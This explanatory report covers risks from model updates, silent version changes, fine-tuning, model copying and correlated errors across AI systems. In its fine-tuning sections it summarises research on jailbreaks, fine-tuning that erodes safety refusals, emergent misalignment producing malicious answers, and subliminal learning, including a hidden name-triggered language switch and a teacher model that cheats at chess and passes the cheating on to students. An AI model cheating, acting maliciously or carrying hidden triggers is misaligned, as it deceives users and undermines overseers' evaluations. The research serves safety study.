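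The first of Anthropic's three serving faults of 2025 began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service.

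The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third resulted from a repair. In December 2024 engineers had worked around a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which now made the same request succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

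Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes. Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's includes an estimate of the harm to deployers or users.

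### Silent updates

A silent update is one that a provider makes without changing the version name or notifying deployers. OpenAI's April update fits this description, since the model was still called GPT-4o. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions safety, cost and infrastructure as reasons for such changes. For example, a provider can save money by rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, which may slightly alter its answers.

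*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common unannounced changes are. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to up to 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, and recorded the probabilities of possible first words of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests but shift abruptly when the underlying system changes. In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights.

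Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a total of 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or roughly one every two years. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or a better model from a worse one, and its strict threshold will miss small changes. No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

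A version name protects a deployer only if it always refers to the same model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine providers they examined offer dated or numbered versions. Several also offer aliases, general names that the provider redirects to newer versions. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, but a deployer that did not read the notes would have received each new model without changing its code. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list showing which version each alias currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in its safety report.

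### When a provider retires a version

Deployers can ask for one fixed version in every request, a practice called version pinning, but this works only until the provider retires that version. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its old versions for just a few months.

The deadline for moving off a model can depend on where a deployer rents it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For one Cohere model, the gap was about eleven months. A hospital that runs downloaded weights has no such deadline.

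A deployer that waits until the last moment may have to skip several versions at once, which can make the move harder. Yu and colleagues found that previously correct judgements were less stable across major changes of generation. A common deadline also means that many deployers switch to the successor, and encounter its faults, at about the same time.

### The cost of keeping the old version

An old version keeps its flaws, and attackers can learn them. Chen and colleagues tried a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, on 100 sensitive questions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them directly, and the June version answered 31%. The March version also did worse in an agent that looked up facts on Wikipedia. The agent gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version, partly because the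 March version often failed to follow the format that the agent's software required.

Reverting an update can also cause more negative flips than the update itself. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of all judgements from right to wrong, while moving back would have turned 21.8% from right to wrong. A deployer that stayed with Llama 3 to keep the right answers lost in the update would have missed more than three times as many that only Llama 3.1 got right.

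In the triage example, the update also fixes more errors than it adds, but its benefit to patients depends on how many errors the nurses catch. Suppose they catch half of the errors they have learned to expect and a tenth of the unfamiliar ones. The old version makes 100,000 errors per million patients, and the nurses miss 50,000 of them. The new version repeats 34,000 of those errors, of which the nurses miss 17,000, and adds 36,000 unfamiliar ones, of which they miss 32,400. They now miss 49,400 in total, so at first the update makes almost no difference to patients. If the nurses get to know the new version as well as they knew the old one before the next update arrives, the total falls to 35,000.

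## How fine-tuning and copying pass flaws to other models

Copying a model, unlike updating it, leaves the original in place and adds new models, each with an owner who can change it further. Developers make these new models in four main ways: fine-tuning a model on their own examples, merging the weights of several models, compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, or training another model on its outputs. The first three methods pass on the original weights in altered form, while the last passes on only the original model's answers or the probabilities behind them.

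### The family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. They built family trees from the parent model that each owner had named. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. It had 18 direct children, of which 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the fine-tuned models, and none of the compressed ones, had children of their own.

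Most model family trees are wide and shallow. Based on the study's counts, about 21% of the fine-tuned models with a recorded parent also have a recorded grandparent, and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent, though some lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original.

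Some properties change in a consistent direction from one generation of models to the next. The licence changes in 15% of parent–child pairs, usually to a more permissive one, and the change sometimes appears to breach the parent's terms. Parents tend to list many languages, while their descendants tend to list only a few, most often English. A child's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of descendants have documentation that shows signs of being automatically generated.

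Owners declare these properties, which do not show whether a behavioural flaw survives from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues could also count only relationships owners had recorded, so a hospital's private fine-tuned copy would not appear in any tree.

### Inherited flaws and missing repairs

Security flaws in model files are easier to trace than flaws in behaviour. Some older file formats can run hidden code when a program loads the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged for this and related dangers, and found that 419 models had been fine-tuned from 136 of them. One of those 136, a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four of those versions had moved to a safer file format.

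The scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 children, which is probably an undercount because it had not checked most of the sentiment model's children. Still, inheritance seems to explain only a small part of the known problem, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent have a flagged parent.

Checking a model's file format does not reveal a flaw in its behaviour, such as a tendency to underrate chest pain in young women. Fine-tuning on other cases may leave the flaw unchanged, hide it or make it worse. Even if the parent model's developer corrects the flaw, this does not change copies that others have already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer of a downloadable model cannot recall copies or make anyone install a new version.

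The owner of a fine-tuned copy usually can't install the corrected parent either, because that would discard the fine-tuning. The owner has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent and test the result, including for negative flips. Some owners will no longer have the training data.

### Safety behaviour that fine-tuning weakens

Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws that the original model didn't have. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this even if nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this by testing Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Training on a small set of deliberately harmful examples removed most of the models' safeguards. Training on popular collections of ordinary instructions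 and answers also weakened the safeguards, but less.

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. According to research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), it mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the model's weights, so later training can easily disturb its effects.

More recent tests cover many more models. *SafeTune* (2026) put models through a short round of harmless fine-tuning and measured refusals on seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models scored lower than their parents, in one case by 64.5 percentage points. The loss varied too much by model and subject for a deployer to predict it from the subject alone. *SafeGene* (2026) covers five model families and four tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time against the parent models, whose defences were already weak, and 39.9% of the time after ordinary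 fine-tuning.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automatic judges score unreliably. Its conclusions about fine-tuning depended on the benchmark and the judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a sound estimate requires repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests several times, which few deployers are likely to pay for.

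### Fine-tuned models in medicine

Medicine has the most direct evidence from a critical sector, because researchers can compare published medical models with their general-purpose parents. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested safety in medical conversations in Japanese. Medical fine-tuning lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models, from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with another medical version, which did worse on every safety-related measure. It handled contradictions less well and showed stronger demographic bias, which probably matter more in a triage tool than a lower refusal rate.

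Two other tests of the same model families had opposite results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1, had a failure rate on high-risk medical questions 59.6 percentage points higher than its parent model's. Aloe, another version, failed 23.9% of the time, compared with 59.7% for its own parent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found instead that UltraMedical was safer than its parent and Aloe was less safe.

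One test used medical questions, and the other had the models control a care robot. The first study also compared Aloe with the raw Llama model, which had not been trained as an assistant and was therefore easier to improve on. It attributes the improvement to safety examples in Aloe's training data. That is plausible, but the second result suggests that the benefit may not extend to other kinds of work.

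All four studies tested published models in a laboratory, so they do not show how often fine-tuning has harmed patients. That would be hard to find out, because most of the Chinese hospital announcements did not even state the model's version.

### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening old safeguards, fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

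Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested it in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts when asked 44 unrelated questions. Models trained on the correct answers did not, so the incorrect answers caused the behaviour, not fine-tuning itself.

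Other researchers have found high rates in open models:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misaligned answers to questions outside the training subject at 26.8% after narrow medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.
- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, which gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

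The two studies used different questions and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", had become much more active. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad answers then strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

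*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on such human-written pages did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. A hospital that trains on model-written examples is therefore closer to the conditions that produced misalignment in the experiment than one that uses only its own notes.

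A few mistakes in the training data are unlikely to have such a visible effect. OpenAI trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers, and mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona pattern was already more active with 5% bad data, before behavioural tests detected any misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning for someone with access to the model's internals.

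The effect was also easy to reverse in GPT-4o. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. However, an owner who has not noticed the problem has no reason to retrain. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also reports only partial recovery in a model that processes images as well as text.

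### Traits passed through unrelated data

Removing bad answers from training data written by a model may not stop that model's flaws from being passed on. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a student on them, and the student then favoured owls too. The preference passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*.

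The proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it generates, in a way that depends on its internal structure. When a student with the same structure is trained to match those numbers, its weights can move in the same direction as the teacher's did, so it also acquires the preference. In a model with a different structure, the same numbers have little connection with owls.

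Later experiments suggest that some transfer can occur without a shared starting model, though strong transfer requires one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. When asked about favourite animals, the Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found weak transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data or design.

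Dubiński and colleagues also passed on traits more worrying than a preference for owls. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its number sequences, students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Ordinary tests could easily miss the switch to French because it happens only when a prompt contains a woman's name.

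These experiments used settings that favour transfer. In the main tests of both traits, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word, which contain much more information than the words themselves. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the effect matters in commercial systems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile even in the laboratory. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the instructions used in its training, but in 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. A deployer may well train and run its model under the same instructions, so this result is only partly reassuring.

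A hospital would meet the main condition for passing on hidden traits if it had a model write practice triage cases and then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on them. Some of DeepSeek's small distilled models start from Qwen models rather than a copy of their teacher, so hidden traits should pass to them only weakly. They can still learn mistakes visible in the teacher's answers.

### Recalling a flaw from 1,000 descendants

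Suppose researchers discover that a downloadable model underestimates the seriousness of chest pain in young women. Its developer releases a corrected version, but 1,000 public models already descend from the original. If they follow the pattern on Hugging Face, about 786 were made directly from the original, 157 were made from those 786, and 57 are further removed.

| | Trace | Notify | Repair |
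|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's developer | Public descendants with a recorded line to the parent | Owners it can identify | The parent only |
| Hugging Face | The same | Owners with accounts on the site | None; it can remove a model but not stored copies |
| Descendant's owner | Its parent, if documented, and any recorded children | Its own known users | Its own model |
| Hospital using a descendant | Whatever its supplier discloses | Its staff and supplier | Its own copy, if it has one; otherwise it can use its fallback |

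Tracing a model's descendants depends on an unbroken chain of records. If 80% of models name their parent, a search starting from the original model finds 80% of its children, 64% of its grandchildren and 51% of the next generation, or about 758 descendants in all. The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure may be lower. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Only 28% of the publishers and 31% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, and at least 40% of each group named undocumented base models as an obstacle. Fewer than 6% of the people invited took part, so the survey figures are rough.

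Hidden marks in a model's weights or outputs could help identify its descendants when there are no records of their origin. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites tests in which fine-tuning, merging or compression made marks in the outputs undetectable.

Notices can go only to owners who can be identified. Nguyen and colleagues found that security warnings stay attached to the individual model while its copies spread elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers have no central point from which to observe the use of downloaded weights. The 1,000 does not include private copies, whose number is unknown.

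Repair then depends on whether each owner acts. Suppose half of those notified do, and each must wait for a corrected version of their model's parent. A repair then has a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of passing down each link. It reaches 314 children, 25 grandchildren and four models further down, leaving 657 of the 1,000 unrepaired.

Owners would not have to wait if they could patch their existing models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a way to patch weakened safety behaviour without retraining. If a similar patch existed for the chest-pain flaw, the total would rise from 343 to 379. Complete records without a patch would raise it to 439. If every notified owner applied the patch, the total would rise to 758, even with incomplete records.

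A provider that fine-tunes and hosts all 1,000 models itself can identify every customer, notify them on the same day and withdraw the flawed models. Repairing the models takes longer, because someone must repeat each customer's fine-tuning on the corrected parent model and test the result.

A hospital running its own copy of a model can protect its patients without a complete record of the model's origins. It can run stored chest-pain cases through the tool and switch to its fallback if the results are poor. Ajibode and colleagues found that both publishers and users rely more on such tests than on tracing a model's origins when they suspect a flaw. But the hospital has to hear about the flaw first, and the parent model's developer may not know that the hospital has a copy.

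## Why different models make the same mistakes

Models that were not derived from the same model can still fail on the same cases. Their errors are correlated if this happens more often than it would if their errors were independent. If one hospital's triage tool underestimates how urgently a patient needs care, going to a second hospital that uses a different model improves the patient's chance of a correct rating only if the two models tend to misjudge different patients.

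Much of the theory concerns hiring, where several employers judge the same people.

### A more accurate algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still hire weaker staff than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for a simple model of hiring. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own interviewer or an algorithm available to both. Then, in random order, each firm hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. Interviewers make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

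Suppose there are three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. An interviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first with probability 2/3, and second or last with probability 1/6 each. The algorithm is more accurate, with probabilities of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices. They miss the outstanding applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.5% of the time. If both use interviewers, the firm that hires first misses the outstanding applicant a third of the time, but the second firm hires that person in three-quarters of those cases, so together they miss the applicant only 8.3% of the time.

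The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| The firm uses | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interviewer | 45.8% | 42.7% |
| The algorithm | 51.0% | 43.8% |

A firm is more likely to hire the outstanding applicant if it uses the algorithm, whether or not its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring that applicant, compared with 45.8% when neither does. The two firms do best collectively when only one uses it, in which case one of them hires the applicant about 94% of the time.

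The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In this example, an algorithm that ranked the outstanding applicant first more than five times in six would do better than two interviewers, even if both firms used it. But Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the interviewers are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The theorem requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top choice in each is still better, on average, than the second choice. It also requires that the firm that hires second does better when its rival has chosen less accurately. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. In another, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and there are cases where sharing helps.

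The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three applicants and two firms, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. With four applicants and three firms, the average quality of a hire is 0.551 instead of 0.552, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each choose the advice that suits them best still get at least half the total quality they could get by coordinating. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms, provided that no hire has negative value and that, roughly, every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. Losses can still be large under this guarantee, and if rankings can violate the ordering condition without restriction, no minimum share is guaranteed.

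The loss occurs even when the algorithm is working normally, and a firm would have trouble noticing it, because its own tests would correctly show that the algorithm is more accurate than its interviewers.

### People whom every system fails

Average quality is also a poor guide to whether every firm will reject the same applicant. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies considering ten excellent candidates, where each company wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. At that same error rate, two people get no offers if all three companies reject the same pair, but everyone gets at least two offers if no one is rejected twice.

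Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had earlier proposed a way to measure the difference:

homogenisation = Pr(every system fails the person) ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

Independent systems would produce a value of 1, and a higher value means that failures fall on the same people. Both papers use "systemic failure" to mean that every system fails the same person, which does not imply that a whole service has failed.

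Toups and colleagues looked for shared failures in commercial systems that recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. They compared three systems on each task, using 11 datasets in all. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. In all 11 datasets, shared failures were more common than they would have been if the systems' errors were independent.

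Improving one system did little for the people whom all of them failed. Cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected but, on average, only 10% of the errors it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 78 cases in one dataset that all three systems had failed. It also began to fail on 78 others that its two competitors already got wrong, so the number of shared failures did not change.

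Shared training data is one cause of overlapping errors. Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of small models either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often, but a deployer comparing accuracy figures would not have seen this, because accuracy was almost identical under the two approaches.

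Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on the same foundation model had fewer overlapping errors than classifiers trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of the small photograph collection, and that the foundation model's much broader training helped the others avoid this. Among the classifiers built on the foundation model, errors overlapped more when the model's weights stayed fixed than when fine-tuning adjusted them.

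People make correlated errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. However, the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with the patient's skin tone, while the models' overlap was greatest on the darkest skin. On those images, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they failed together slightly less often than they would have with independent errors.

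### Why applicants may gain on average

If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm can change who gets hired but not how many people do. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyses a market with many firms and applicants, where firms agree on what makes a good applicant but can only estimate how good each one is.

In this model, when all firms use the same estimate, an applicant who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. If firms judge independently, offers are spread more widely, and many applicants have to accept a firm lower on their list. Applicants who find jobs are therefore better off on average under the shared algorithm.

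When firms share a hiring algorithm, they do worse, and so do some of the strongest applicants. If many firms judge a strong applicant independently, at least one is almost certain to rate them highly, provided that very large scoring errors are rare enough. As a result, firms that judge independently hire almost exclusively the best people, even if each firm's judgement is poor. A shared algorithm gives each applicant only one score, so a strong applicant who scores badly by chance is rejected everywhere. But sharing an algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, because each extra application adds less to their chances.

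The average gain depends on the number of places being fixed, as it often is for jobs and university admissions. Correct diagnoses aren't limited in this way, so if the triage tools at every hospital miss a patient's sepsis, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They compared each pair of models using answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

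When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, where every question had three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33.3% by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

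Some of the overlap in errors was associated with shared origins. With other factors held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even across different companies and architectures.

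Models from different companies may not be independent of each other. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The comparison with chance makes these figures look more surprising than they are, because it assumes every wrong answer is equally likely. Two students who forget the same step in a calculation will choose the same wrong option without copying from each other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

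Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, a common way to save on human graders. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right. In the study, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using the scores that 20 language models gave to real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen model's scores for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had picked a quarter of the applicants at random, independently of the others, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

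If all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and left out 75% instead of 20%, so using a variety of models greatly reduced exclusion. But 20 perfect evaluators would also have agreed on the top quarter and left out 75%, so the exclusion rate measures how much firms agree, whether or not they are right.

Another simulation addressed this by limiting the number of jobs and comparing the models' choices with human ratings of the applicants. Among the markets that used language models, the strongest applicants were least likely to be hired when every firm used the same model. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models agreed with one another more than a random mix did, but their accuracy more than offset this. As Peng and Garg had predicted, applicants who found jobs did best when all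 the firms shared one model.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models can fail on the same question because it is difficult. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4% of them. Now suppose that 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that each model gets 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is still wrong on 20% of questions overall, but both are wrong on 13%, even though their errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

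Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards to allow for this. Two of the three had worked on the earlier research, Garg on the leaderboard study and Raghavan on the original hiring model. They used item response theory, a method for analysing exams that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

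Pr(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a is how much ability matters on that question. The function Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If two models agree more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulties predict, the excess may be a sign of monoculture. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

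Much of the apparent monoculture then disappeared. The correlations between models shrank sharply on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it can miss the similarity between models that all make the same mistakes. Suppose an analyst tests five triage tools that all underrate chest pain in young women. Every tool fails on those cases, so the analysis classes the cases as hard and finds nothing unusual about the tools. The analyst would discover that the five tools share a weakness only by adding another tool that handles those cases well.

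Jo and colleagues found in real data that whether models appear correlated can depend on which other models are in the comparison. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models did not appear correlated. Correlations among the OpenAI models emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. Correlations also emerged among 40 models of one type that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, once the researchers added models of other types.

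Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so even with more data, an analyst has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement count as ordinary. They recommend trying several defensible baselines and investigating any differences. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the set was too uniform to reveal dependence. On Hugging Face, they concluded that some monoculture exists, because the models seemed to cluster by family and contributor instead of by accuracy or the subjects they were good at.

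The agreement rates in the first study show how likely a second model is to repeat a given error. A deployer seeking a second opinion needs to know this whatever the cause. The reanalysis shows that those rates are weak evidence that common data or methods cause the errors. The cause matters for fixing them. If triage notes leave out the symptom that would reveal a stroke, every model will miss the stroke until the notes improve. If the notes are adequate but the models all learned from records with too few such patients, different training data could help.

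There is some evidence from the older commercial systems that difficulty only partly explains shared errors. Toups and colleagues found that all three systems failed more often on faces whose expression human annotators disagreed about, but they also failed on some that nearly every annotator labelled the same way. The researchers tried to explain the overlap by dividing cases into easy and hard ones, much as in the example above. To fit the data, about a quarter of the cases had to have roughly 3.5 times the average error rate, which they considered extreme. They also point out that a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person.

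### Three models and 568 forecasts

The same dispute affects how to interpret a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes had become known between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. GPT-4o's and Claude's errors correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated at about 0.75 with GPT-4o's and 0.74 with Claude's. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

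The models may have seen some of the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77. The filter would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen, so leaks could still have affected the correlation.

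A bigger problem is that the measure itself creates some of the correlation. Every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, and comparing humans and models on the same questions would be more informative. The study does show that asking all three models adds little. If forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three of them reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

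Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to defer to a chatbot. A nurse or loan officer with less time and less feedback might defer more.

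People and models may make similar errors because the models learned from what people wrote. Before ChatGPT's launch, the community and the models were most overconfident about "yes" on largely the same topics, though the correlation of 0.87 is based on only five topics. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, possibly by chance.

### Training accurate models that err differently

If models often share errors because they share data, a developer might try to train several models that make mistakes about different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far this can be done with one dataset. Its results are mathematical and concern models that answer yes or no to questions with a single right answer.

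Suppose a newly trained model has a probability q of misjudging a particular person. If k developers train models on k separate datasets, the probability that all of them misjudge that person is qᵏ. If q is 10% and there are three models, this probability is 0.1%. How close can several models trained on the same dataset come to that figure?

Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on where the errors come from. Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Training again on the same data may correct an error caused by an unlucky choice, but it will not correct one that occurs because the data lack the necessary examples.

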